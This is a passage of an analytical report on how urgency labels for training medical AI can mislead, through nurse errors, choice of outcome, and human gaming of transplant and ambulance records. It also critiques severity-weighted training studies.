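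The designers wanted the model to err on the side of caution. If the recorded level is y and the model answers c, the penalty is

- u × (c − y) if c is greater than y, so the answer is not urgent enough
- o × (y − c) if c is less than y, so the answer is too urgent
- 0 if c equals y

with u greater than o. Training multiplies the penalty for each possible answer by the probability the model gives it, adds up the results, and includes the total in the loss. Suppose u is 3 and o is 1, and the model gives a patient a 60% chance of level 2 and a 40% chance of level 3. If the recorded level is 2, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If it is 3, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

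Qiang and colleagues chose a ratio of 3 after trying several.

| Ratio of u to o | Too low, MIMIC-IV-ED | Too high, MIMIC-IV-ED | Too low, MC-MED | Too high, MC-MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 13.0% | 12.6% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 19.8% |

On both datasets, raising the penalty ratio from 1 to 3 cut undertriage by about a quarter and slightly reduced the total number of errors. At a ratio of 5, undertriage fell further but total errors rose. When the model could abstain on the 20% of MIMIC-IV-ED cases where its confidence was lowest, undertriage among the rest was 4.7%.

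The penalty depends only on how many levels the model is off by. Calling a level 1 patient level 2 gets the same penalty as calling a level 4 patient level 5, although the first patient may be dying and the second may only need stitches. At Kaiser, the researchers considered only about a third of undertriage clinically meaningful. A penalty like this one may therefore fall mostly on errors that matter little.

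### A level 2 patient recorded as level 3

Suppose a woman arrives with early sepsis and belongs at level 2, but a busy nurse records level 3. With u = 3 and o = 1, training assigns these penalties:

| Model's answer | Penalty with the recorded level, 3 | Penalty with the correct level, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |

Training penalizes the model for the right answer but not for repeating the nurse's mistake. Raising u to 30 wouldn't help the patient, because this safety penalty applies only to answers less urgent than the recorded level, which here are levels 4 and 5. The record both supplies the wrong answer and hides that undertriage was dangerous for this patient.

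But a model that doesn't memorise individual patients will learn from the average of cases like hers. Suppose nurses record a share q of these patients as level 3 and the rest correctly as level 2. The average penalty is then q for answering 2 and 3 × (1 − q) for answering 3, so answering 2 has the lower average penalty as long as q is below 3/4. With equal penalties, the limit would be 1/2. Unequal penalties can therefore make up for some undertriage in the records, if nurses get enough similar cases right.

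Real records can fall between these limits. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses' levels with a physician's for 1,505 children. The physician put 129 of them at level 2. Nurses had put 48 of those at level 2, 62 at level 3 and 19 at level 4. If a model could recognise these children as a group, answering 3 would bring a lower total penalty than answering 2 under equal penalties (67 points against 100). With a ratio of 3, answering 2 would bring the lower total (100 against 163).

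That calculation assumes conditions that favor the penalty. In practice, some of these children would look much like others who really belonged at level 3, so the model could not treat them as a separate group. CRS-Triage also has an ordinary classification loss, which pulls the model's answers towards whatever nurses recorded most often. If nearly all the nurses at a hospital overlook the same kind of patient, q rises above 3/4 and the model learns to overlook those patients too.

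Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, found that the same urgency levels consistently carried more risk for older patients in MIMIC-IV-ED, one of the datasets behind CRS-Triage. At the same levels, patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of death or early admission to intensive care of patients aged 18 to 64. The levels also ranked the older patients' risk less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.754 compared with 0.818. A model trained to match these levels can reproduce them perfectly and still underestimate older patients' risk.

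The test results can't show this because they use the same records. Putting the woman with sepsis at level 3 counts as correct, and putting her at level 2 counts as overtriage. A model that copied its nurses exactly would score 0% for both undertriage and overtriage. If those nurses were as accurate as the ones at Kaiser, the model would still put about a third of critical patients at level 3 or lower.

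### Agreement with nurses

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 117,247 visits to a children's hospital, using the nurses' levels as the correct answers. On 353 test cases, the model's answer differed from the nurse's 51.7% of the time before training and 25.9% afterwards. The researchers describe this result as agreement with routine practice, not clinical correctness. They note that overtriage among the hospital's level 3 patients regularly exceeds 25%, and that a model trained on the hospital's records may learn to overtriage too.

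Physicians have reviewed 100 of the test cases so far and agreed with the nurse in 74. The model also agreed with the nurse about 74% of the time, but it could agree with the physicians anywhere from about 48% of the time to nearly always. Agreement would be nearly total if the model and the physicians disagreed with the nurses about the same patients and gave those patients the same levels, and about 48% if they disagreed with the nurses about different patients. A model that corrects the nurses' mistakes could therefore get the same score against the nurses' levels as one that adds mistakes of its own.

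Aljohani and colleagues also excluded Level 1 patients from the evaluation because these patients, who are among those with the most at stake, usually bypass the triage desk. They left out mental health emergencies and visits with incomplete notes as well. The researchers plan to build a new test from patients' outcomes and use of resources.

### Labels taken from outcomes

Designers can also train a model to predict what happens to patients instead of what nurses record. Hindsight is less of a problem here than in judging nurses, because the model can learn a probability. In the earlier example, 5 of 100 patients with the same chest pain needed a critical treatment. A model trained on those outcomes would learn a risk of 5%, which is the right estimate for each patient on arrival. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a high level is justified when the risk is above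 1/21, or about 4.8%, so all 100 patients should get one.

Someone still has to choose the outcome, and the choice greatly changes the apparent error rate. In *Comment on van wegen et al*, Mirhaghi (2025) used another team's data to compare several outcomes for the same index. Undertriage was 11% among patients who died in the emergency department, but 40% among those who went to intensive or coronary care. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) combined 27 studies and found that nurses had given a high urgency level to about 82% of patients who died soon afterwards, and to a similar share of those who went to intensive care. They say the field has no generally accepted standard for urgency, and use these two outcomes as substitutes.

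Death is a poor stakes label for patients whom doctors can save, because the better a hospital treats a dangerous condition, the less dangerous that condition looks in patient outcomes. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may die within minutes without adrenaline but go home the same day after getting it. The nurse should record level 1, but a label based on death or intensive care would mark the visit as low-stakes.

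Treatment works better as a label for that patient, because the adrenaline is in the record. But the label depends on who gets treated. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted future costs as a proxy for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing that disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

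The same thing could happen with triage labels. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two equally ill groups need a critical treatment. Doctors treat everyone who needs it in the first group but miss three in ten in the second. A model trained to predict who gets the treatment would estimate the risk at 10% for the first group and 7% for the second. If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for high urgency is about 9%, so the model would assign the first group a high urgency level and the second a low one. Unequal treatment would also distort the Kaiser comparisons. A patient who needed a critical treatment but never got it would count as correctly triaged at level 3, so the real gap between groups could be larger than the study found.

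The choice of outcome may also explain why studies disagree about older patients. At Kaiser, people aged 80 and over had a 34% lower adjusted risk of undertriage than those aged 18 to 29. In Brazil, where physicians chose the level afterwards, Hinson and colleagues found more undertriage among older patients, and Nguyen found that older patients had nearly twice the risk of younger patients at the same level. If a frail patient of 90 declines ventilation and dies, level 3 may count as correct under the Kaiser rules because the patient received no critical treatment, while Nguyen's measure includes the death. The studies also differ in other ways, and a death does not prove that faster care would have helped.

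Children's mental health visits raise a different problem, because the worst outcome may come after the child leaves. ALiEM's *mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI* summarises a study of 74,564 such visits, which judged the levels nurses assigned by vital signs, consciousness, pain, emergency drugs, resources and whether the child stayed in hospital. By that standard, nurses rated 57% of the children as too urgent and 8.5% as not urgent enough. They put 83.5% of them at level 2, which the index recommends for anyone who is a danger to themselves or others.

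*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* notes that the index doesn't count constant one-to-one observation as a resource. A suicidal teenager with normal vital signs may need someone to watch her all night but hardly any tests. If she goes home safely, her record may look like overtriage, and a model trained on such records could learn to treat suicidal teenagers as a low priority.

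## Transplant lists and ambulance calls where urgency labels were gamed

Most of the nurses in the previous section had little to gain from a wrong urgency level. But a hospital that wants a donor heart for its patient gains from a high urgency level, and an ambulance service with a target gains when its slow calls don't count as emergencies. If recorded urgency changes in such a setting, someone may have falsified the record, or doctors may have given a patient an unnecessary treatment because it raises the urgency level. Practice may also have changed for honest reasons, such as sicker patients. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and it is often impossible to tell from the available evidence which one is right.

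### Heart patients ranked by their treatment

The United States ranks adults waiting for a donor heart by status. Until October 2018 there were three statuses, and 1A was the most urgent. Patients could qualify for 1A if they were on high doses of inotropes, drugs that help the heart pump, or had an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that inflates and deflates inside the main artery. These treatments counted because only very ill people were thought to need them. But doctors choose the treatment, so they had a good deal of control over the label.

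William Parker, a physician at the University of Chicago, led a study of 12,726 heart transplant candidates from 2010 to 2015 who did not meet the usual criteria for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot supply the body with enough blood. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Variation in Treatment of Heart Transplant Candidates* (2018), 11.6% of them still got high-dose inotropes or a balloon pump. The share ranged from 2.1% in the quarter of hospitals that used these treatments least to 27.6% in the quarter that used them most, and adjusting for differences between patients hardly changed the gap. The odds of such treatment were 50% higher at hospitals with at least two local competitors, with a plausible range of 7% to 111%.

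The link with competition suggests that the incentive mattered, because having rival hospitals nearby doesn't make a patient sicker. But the study can't show which patients were overtreated. Some had good reasons for intensive treatment that the shock criteria don't cover, such as failing organs. There is also no sign of falsified records here.

The treatment also benefited the patients who got it. Cardiovascular Business, a trade publication, reported that candidates at the most aggressive hospitals received a heart after a median of 146 days, compared with 412 days at the least aggressive ones, and that more of them survived. A doctor who considers only their own patient therefore has a reason to escalate treatment, even though doing so disadvantages people further down the list.

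### The 2018 rule change

The new system has six statuses and requires evidence of shock for some treatments. Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared 1,567 patients listed between December 2018 and April 2019 with 1,606 listed in the same months a year earlier. They worked out each earlier patient's status under the new system to show what the list would look like if practice had stayed the same.

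The share of patients at status 2, the second most urgent, was 14 percentage points higher than expected. The shares at statuses 3, 4 and 6 were 5, 4 and 8 points lower, respectively. The share of patients listed with balloon pumps rose by 4 points, while the share listed with low-dose inotropes fell by 18 points.

Sicker patients are unlikely to explain a change this large within a year. But the record looks the same whether a doctor switched a patient from drugs to a pump because it would raise the patient's transplant status or because the doctor thought it was better medicine.

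The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the waiting lists, had put patients with balloon pumps in status 2 because they died about as often as others in that group. In *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for the network's board, Carmack (2023) reports that the share of patients with a pump at the time of transplant then rose from 13% to nearly 40%, and that the waiting-list death rate of patients with pumps moved closer to that of status 3. Pumps had kept people alive before 2018 too, so the most likely explanation is that hospitals were now using them in patients who were less ill. Commenters had warned of this in 2016, because a balloon pump is easier to insert than the other devices that qualify.

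The network responded by requiring hospitals to show that inotropes had failed before they used a pump, except in emergencies. It applied the same rule to other devices that doctors insert through a blood vessel, so that hospitals wouldn't switch to those. It exempted devices that need major surgery, reasoning that nobody would operate just to raise a patient's status.

Between 65% and 83% of 2,206 earlier pump listings would have failed the new test. These figures don't measure how many listings hospitals gamed, because hospitals had no reason at the time to try inotropes first or to document it carefully. The estimate is a range because two sets of forms give different counts of how many of the same patients had received the drugs. The rule took effect in September 2025, according to the OPTN/SRTR annual report on heart transplants for 2024, and no measurement of its effect appears to be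 available yet.

### Exceptions and review boards

A hospital can also request a status for which its patient doesn't qualify, by arguing that the patient is as ill as those who do. The designers of the 2018 system expected fewer of these exceptions. *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) found that exceptions rose from 3.4% to 17.8% of new listings, and from 10.0% to 32.3% of transplants.

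Whether this is gaming depends on whether the arguments are true. Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* by comparing how often patients died or became too ill for a transplant among 17,116 candidates. The table gives each group's risk as a multiple of the risk in status 6, the least urgent.

| Status | Met the standard criteria | Listed by exception |
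|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Patients with a status 2 exception had somewhat lower risk than others in status 2, but about three times the risk of standard patients in status 3. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions had higher risk than the rest. Coemans and colleagues conclude that high-priority exceptions are appropriately placed. These are averages, however, so a minority of patients could still have been placed in a higher status than they should have been.

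Regional boards of transplant specialists review status exception requests, but patients get the new status as soon as the hospital applies. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, followed 11,508 candidates with such requests from 2018 to 2025. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. 26.1% of the patients had already received their new heart before a board received the paperwork, which took a median of three days.

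They included 174 patients whose requests the boards later denied. Of the 86 who received a heart at status 2, an estimated 43 belonged in status 4 and 24 in status 6. Records of who else was in line existed for 163 of the 174. If those patients had been listed at their proper status, their hearts could have gone first to 11,374 other candidates, of whom 163 died or became too ill within six weeks. Most of the candidates who died or became too ill would probably not have been saved, since each heart could go to only one person. A denial also doesn't prove bad faith, and Ahn and colleagues note that some patients may have met criteria that the data don't record.

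Several changes to the review process offer evidence on what works:

- In 2018 the network moved reviews to boards outside the hospital's own region, so that reviewers would not be competing for the same hearts. Golbus and colleagues found that these boards approved 95.7% of initial requests. They had no approval figures from before the change, so its effect is unknown.
- A national board with written guidance now reviews requests for children. Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals have since differed less in their use of top-status exceptions. But *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* found that 35% of the 1,108 children in its sample were still listed by exception, and that the board approved nearly every request that followed the guidance.
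- For livers, a national board has decided requests before the patient gains priority since 2019. According to Ahn and colleagues, decisions became faster and approvals fell significantly, with no change in deaths on the waiting list.

The liver board has the clearest measured benefit, but the network centralised the reviews and issued guidance at the same time, so the advance review may not be the only cause.

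Ahn and colleagues also suggest checking requests against a newer risk score based mainly on five blood tests. They describe it as independent of the choice of therapy, but this is only partly true, because it leaves out inotropes and balloon pumps but includes several more invasive devices. One of these is a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs, which few doctors would use just to raise a score.

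### Falsified liver scores in Germany

Germany had already tried objective criteria. In 2006 it replaced a more clinical system for allocating livers with the MELD score, which predicts the risk of death within three months. The score uses three blood values: bilirubin, creatinine and the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. In its standard form, with bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, it is

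MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Dialysis lowers creatinine, which would make a patient with failing kidneys look healthier. *Experiences from six years* explains that the rules therefore set creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had at least two dialyses in the past week. Two false entries in a dialysis record that week would add 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points, for a patient whose real value is 1.0, on a scale that runs from 6 to 40.

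In 2012 it emerged that several German liver transplant centres had manipulated their waiting lists. *Volume and outcome relation in German liver transplant centers* reports that the manipulations made patients appear more urgent than they were. The centres falsified information rather than overtreating patients, and the design of the score may help explain why. A doctor can raise a heart patient's status by inserting a pump. The liver score is calculated from laboratory values, and doctors have no comparable treatment that raises bilirubin, so it is easier to cheat by falsifying the inputs.

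National statistics could not have exposed the false entries, because scores could also rise for legitimate reasons. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that the average score at one German centre rose from 16.3 to 22.4 in the year after MELD was introduced. This was intended, since the new system gives livers to the sickest patients first. By 2010, 43% of German patients who received a liver through the score had 30 points or more. A shortage of donor livers would also push scores up, because patients get sicker while they wait.

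To tell these explanations apart, an auditor has to compare the reported values with the laboratory's files, and the dialysis entries with the dialysis unit's log. Even that would not catch a doctor who sent the laboratory another patient's blood.

The scandal led to calls for more government control and for closing some of the 24 centres, although a leading argument for closures was the quality of surgery. Even with an objective formula, which limits what doctors can argue about, someone has to check the numbers.

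### The eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services sort emergency calls into categories. They had to reach 75% of Category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 to 2005 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each ambulance trust, the public body that runs a local service. Trusts that missed the target by a wide margin got zero stars, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs.

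Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared standards that counted heavily towards star ratings with standards that counted little or not at all. Categories B and C are the less urgent calls.

| Standard | Role in the ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Trusts meeting it, 2003–04 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
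| 95% of category A within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of B and C within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of B and C within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

Reported performance improved mainly where the ratings rewarded it. Some of the improvement was real, as in Essex, where new managers bought vehicles and improved staffing. Some trusts allegedly disadvantaged rural patients by moving ambulances into towns, where crews could reach more calls in time. Such moves involve no false records and may get help to more people quickly, but they are probably not what the target's designers wanted.

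Inspectors also found that staff at one trust had "corrected" responses of more than eight minutes to less than eight. They then looked for signs of this in every trust's data. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually as response time increases, without a jump at eight minutes. The inspectors fitted a trend to the calls that crews reached in the eighth minute, used it to predict the number in the ninth, and compared the prediction with the record. If the trend predicts 300 calls and the record has 180, about 120 are missing from the ninth minute, probably because someone changed their times to less than eight minutes.

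About a third of trusts had made such corrections. One trust's data had a spike at every whole minute because staff rounded times by hand, not because of gaming. The test is worse at recognising real effort, because a crew that hurries to arrive at 7:55 also reduces the number of arrivals in the ninth minute. The inspectors estimated that corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20%. This suggests that most of the improvement was real, but the estimate covers only altered times, not late starts to the clock or changes to a call's category.

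The category matters most here because it is the stakes label. The share of calls in category A varied fivefold between trusts. Each trust could define the category, so honest differences in judgement could explain part of that variation. But staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected to reach it in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Changing a call's category leaves no spike in response times at eight minutes, so the scarcity of evidence is weak reassurance.

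A government audit in 2006 found that six of 31 ambulance trusts had misreported their response times. Some had started the clock late, and others had changed a call's category afterwards to fit the time achieved.

Inspection alone did not stop the practice. Inspectors named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders in 2003, but auditors later found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. A 2005 review removed some discretion by starting the clock when a call reaches the control room, but it left the definition of category A unclear. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also measuring how many patients regain a heartbeat after cardiac arrest. If response times improve but that number doesn't, someone should check the records.

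### Training on gamed labels

None of these studies trained a model on the records, so the consequences for training are an inference. A model trained to predict a label learns whatever determined the label, including the incentive to game it.

Suppose an ambulance service receives 1,000 life-threatening calls and reaches 700 of them in time. It could raise its reported rate from 70% to 75% by downgrading 67 of the late calls (700/933), which would leave 67 life-threatening calls labeled as less urgent. It could also reach 75% by upgrading 200 minor calls that it answered quickly (900/1,200), which would add 200 false alarms.

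After the downgrades, the labels still have a high recall of 93%, but every emergency they miss is a late call, and late calls tend to come from remote places. If 80 of the 1,000 calls came from outlying villages and all 67 downgrades were among them, 84% of the villages' emergencies would be labelled ordinary. The triage model's penalty ratio of 3 can compensate for wrong labels only when they affect less than 75% of similar cases. A model that takes a call's location as input could therefore learn to treat a heart attack in those villages as not urgent.

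With heart transplants, the extra weight would go to patients at particular hospitals. Suppose status 1A gets a weight of 10 and every other status gets a weight of 1, and that all the patients without shock in Parker's 2018 study should have had a weight of 1. Their average weight would be about 1.2 at the least aggressive hospitals and 3.5 at the most aggressive ones. Removing the treatment from the model's inputs would not correct this, because the extra weight comes from the status label.

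The errors should cluster around the thresholds where a label brings a benefit, but how closely depends on how hard it is to cheat. Ambulance staff mostly altered times just over eight minutes, perhaps because changing 14 minutes to 7 would be hard to explain. A heart transplant exception request takes about the same paperwork for any patient, and many of the patients who received hearts on denied requests had moved up two or more statuses. A designer who discards only borderline cases would remove most of the altered times but miss many of the unjustified exceptions.

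Checking a label against outcomes once is not enough. The balloon pump was a reasonable sign of urgency until using one moved patients up the transplant list, so a designer who had validated it only on records from before 2018 would have trusted it for too long. Ambulance services could keep a record of the category that the call handler chose before anyone knew the arrival time. Training on that first entry would avoid later downgrades, but a handler who already knew that no ambulance was nearby might still have chosen a lower category from the start.

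## Medical training data with severity scores made by software

Patients who send questions to an online doctor have little reason to manipulate a stakes label. But their questions arrive without the urgency level a nurse would record, so researchers who want stakes labels have to produce them. Software is the cheapest way to do this. The risk is that these labels contain almost no information about the stakes.

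### From three probabilities to one weight

In *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, Ahmed Alansary, Molham Mohamed and Ali Hamdi fine-tuned ten small language models to answer patients' questions in Arabic. They used 32,000 questions from MAQA, a dataset that pairs each question with a health professional's answer. A classifier built on AraBERT, an Arabic language model, read each question and produced probabilities that it was non-critical, neutral or critical. Training then multiplied the loss on the answer by

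w = α × p(non-critical) + β × p(neutral) + γ × p(critical)

The researchers kept β at 1 and tried three settings for α and γ: 0.75 and 1.25 (mild), 0.5 and 1.5 (balanced), and 0.25 and 1.75 (strong). Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

w = 1 + d × (p(critical) − p(non-critical))

where d is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A question gets a weight far from 1 only if one of these two probabilities is much larger than the other.

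The classifier's accuracy was about 52%. It labelled 46% of the questions non-critical, 30% neutral and 24% critical. If the true levels had the same mix, always answering "non-critical" would be right 46% of the time. The paper doesn't report what share of the critical questions the classifier identified, or who made the labels it was trained on.

The researchers kept all three probabilities, instead of just the most likely label, to limit the damage from wrong labels. This makes sense if the probabilities are calibrated, because w is then the average weight that questions of this kind would get if their true levels were known, and that average determines the training target. But when the classifier's confidence is low, every weight moves towards 1.

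### Weights that hardly differ

The paper prints the probabilities for three questions, which is enough to work out their weights in the balanced setting.

| Question | Non-critical | Neutral | Critical | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a lump in the neck need surgery? | 32% | 32% | 36% | 1.02 |
| Cheek swollen by a gum inflammation | 37% | 35% | 28% | 0.96 |
| Does turmeric raise blood pressure? | 35% | 36% | 29% | 0.97 |

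An error about the possible tumour counts about 5% more than an error about turmeric. The strong setting widens the gap to only about 8%. With the labels alone, the balanced setting would have given the possible tumour a weight of 1.5 and turmeric a weight of 1.

These three questions may not be typical. A calibrated classifier that is right 52% of the time should give its top label a probability of about 52% on average, but the top labels here got only 36% or 37%. Either these questions were unusually hard to classify, or the classifier gives its top labels too little probability for its accuracy. The next table shows how much difference this makes, assuming every question with the same label gets the same weight.

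| Classifier's probabilities | Weight if labelled critical | Neutral | Non-critical | Share of total weight on questions labelled critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| Like the printed examples | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 52% on the top label, 24% on each other | 1.14 | 1 | 0.86 | 28% |
| 100% on the top label | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 40% |

If the printed examples are representative, weighted training is almost the same as ordinary training.

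### What the score measures

The paper gives each model a percentage score but doesn't name the measure. It is probably BERTScore, the measure used in *Arabic Large Language Models for Medical Text Generation* (Allam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that Hamdi co-wrote. BERTScore matches each word in the model's answer with the most similar word in a reference answer, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages. Scores for AraGPT2-Base are in a similar range in both studies. Fine-tuning raised its score from 55.45% to 63.00% in the earlier study, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it from 54.04% to 59.71% in the severity study.

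A later paper makes it less certain that the measure was BERTScore. Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026) do name BERTScore in *Severity-Aware Curriculum Learning with Multi-Model Response Selection for Medical Text Generation*, but they report a score of 72.51% for AraGPT2-Base before any fine-tuning, so they must have changed the measure, how they computed it or the test questions.

If the measure is BERTScore, the score reflects how closely an answer resembles the professional's, which is only loosely related to safety. The reference answer to the neck-lump question tells the patient to see an oncologist. An otherwise identical answer that told the patient to see a dentist would still score well.

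### Gains without a control

The balanced setting scored 1.9 to 8.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning for all ten models. The table shows five of the models, with the settings in order of strength.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild | Balanced | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2-Base | 54.04% | 59.71% | 59.75% | 66.14% | 65.91% |
| AraGPT2-Medium | 59.16% | 60.14% | 60.48% | 67.18% | 60.55% |
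| Dialect-ar-gpt-2021 | 60.41% | 60.73% | 62.12% | 67.13% | 60.52% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.83% | 57.96% | 58.68% | 66.86% | 65.15% |
| Bloomz-560M | 63.59% | 63.65% | 63.91% | 65.52% | 63.79% |

The paper doesn't break these scores down by severity, so they don't show whether the models got better at the questions that matter most. AraGPT2-Base gained 6.4 points on average. If 24% of the test questions were critical, that average could come from a gain of 27 points on those questions and none on the rest, or from a gain of 8.5 points on the rest and none on the critical ones. A breakdown would distinguish these cases, but it would need better labels than the classifier's, which are 52% accurate and would mix the groups together.

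The paper also doesn't include a run with shuffled weights, which would keep the same 32,000 weights but assign them to questions at random. Shuffling would remove the link between a question's weight and its content without changing the average weight, the spread of the weights or the training code. If AraGPT2-Base still reached about 66%, the severity labels would have contributed nothing, but if it fell back to about 60%, they would account for the gain.

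In the printed formulas, the ordinary loss adds up the errors over all the tokens (words and word fragments) in an answer, while the weighted loss averages them. An answer of 100 tokens therefore counts roughly ten times as much as an answer of 10 tokens under the ordinary loss, but about the same under the weighted loss. If the code follows these formulas, this change is far larger than the 5% difference in weight between a tumour and turmeric. Running the weighted code with every weight set to 1 would show how much of the gain comes from this change.

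The pattern across the three settings is another reason to doubt that the severity labels caused the gain. For AraGPT2-Medium, the weight on the neck-lump question goes from 1.01 to 1.02 to 1.03 as the settings get stronger, while the model's score rises from 60.48% to 67.18% and then falls to 60.55%. It would be surprising if such small changes in the weights caused such large swings. Random variation between runs is a poor explanation too, because the balanced setting came first for all ten models, which would happen by luck about once in 59,000 tries if the three settings were equally good. It may be that 0.5 is a sharp optimum, or the balanced runs may have differed from the others in some way the paper doesn't mention. We can't credit the gain to the severity labels until someone runs the controls.

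### A similar gain from training most on mild cases

A companion study also hints that the labels may not be responsible. *A Severity-Based Curriculum Learning Strategy for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi, 2026) also used 32,000 MAQA questions but labelled them with a keyword rule. A question is labelled critical if it contains terms for emergencies such as severe chest pain or difficulty breathing, moderate if it contains terms such as fever or vomiting, and mild if it contains terms such as headache. A question with several keywords gets the most severe label that applies.

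The rule labels any question without a keyword as mild, so it would tend to miss emergencies that patients describe in unexpected words or that don't involve a symptom yet. For example, "I took forty of these tablets, is that bad?" contains none of the paper's example keywords. The rule also gives a moderate label to one of the printed questions, from a patient who always feels pain on the left side of the chest.

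The labels determined the order of the training examples but did not weight the loss. The models trained first on mild questions, then on mild and moderate ones together, and finally on everything. If each stage made the same number of passes through its data, a mild question appeared three times as often as a critical one. This sampling amounts to a stakes weight of 3 for mild questions and 1 for critical ones, the reverse of what the weighted loss was meant to do.

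The scores still rose, by 1.9 to 6.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and for three of the ten models this method beat the balanced weights. The later stages used lower learning rates and the critical questions came last, so the order may have helped. But the two methods emphasise opposite ends of the severity scale and both improved the scores, so the gains may come from something else they share, such as extra training. This study has no shuffled control either, which would keep the three stages but fill them with random questions.

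### A rule that puts nearly everything at the top

Stakes labels can also fail to separate examples because nearly all of them are high. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, built a dataset for training and testing models that check medical reasoning step by step. Software took correct reasoning about medical questions and inserted errors, such as an invented test result or a missing allergy check. Physicians reviewed which steps were wrong, but a formula set the severity:

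severity = 0.35 × share of steps affected + 0.35 × criticality of the targeted step + 0.30 × seriousness of the error type

The first term increases with the share of steps an error affects. A missed penicillin allergy that affects one step in ten adds 0.035, while a rambling mistake that affects five in ten adds 0.175, even though the missed allergy may be what kills the patient.

A separate rule sorts the examples into four levels, based on the share of steps affected and how critical the targeted step is. Of the 6,870 training examples, it put 44.1% in the critical level, 51.7% in major, 3.4% in moderate and 0.8% in minor. The critical and major shares are high partly because the software was designed to favor important steps when choosing where to insert some kinds of error.

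Zheng and colleagues did not use the levels as training weights. Giving the top two levels, major and critical, a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1 would achieve little, because it would only raise the top two levels' share of the total weight from 95.8% to 99.6%. Only weighting major and critical differently could make much difference to training, and no physician has checked where the line between them falls. The researchers warn that the levels are "not independently physician-rated clinical harm levels".

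Their experiments do include the kind of control that the Arabic studies lack. To test whether examples of missed safety checks teach a model to notice missed safety checks, they removed those examples from one model's training data. From another's, they removed the same number of other examples, matched by source, severity, length and number of errors. The second model, which still saw missed safety checks in training, caught 20 percentage points more of them in testing. Both models had the same amount of training data, so that can't explain the difference.

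### Asking a chat model for a score from 1 to 10

A designer can also ask a chat model how serious something is instead of using a formula. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a list of 100 diseases and asked it to score the severity of each from 1 to 10. They told it to consider how life-threatening the disease can be and how urgently it needs treatment.

The experiment used these scores to choose questions, not to train a model. A language model plays a doctor who must identify a patient's disease by asking yes-or-no questions. The penalty is the number of questions multiplied by the disease's severity score, so a good strategy identifies dangerous diseases quickly. With GPT-4.1 proposing the questions, the new method had a worst-case penalty of 78.3, compared with 110.0 for an earlier method that ignored severity when choosing among them.

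Reusing these scores as training weights would raise several problems. The prompt combines severity with urgency, so the scores don't measure stakes alone. The cost formula also treats a disease scored 10 as ten times as bad as one scored 1, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the ratings would be used as multipliers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible ratio is 10, and the true ratio between septic shock and a cold is surely much higher.

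Each score is also assigned to a disease, not to a patient, which is the same limitation the pneumonia weights have. A designer would need to know the diagnosis behind each training question, and patients usually write because they don't know it. Labelling the text itself, as GPT-4o did for the conversations in a later section, avoids this problem. Cui and colleagues don't report that physicians checked the scores.

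### Agreement with clinicians

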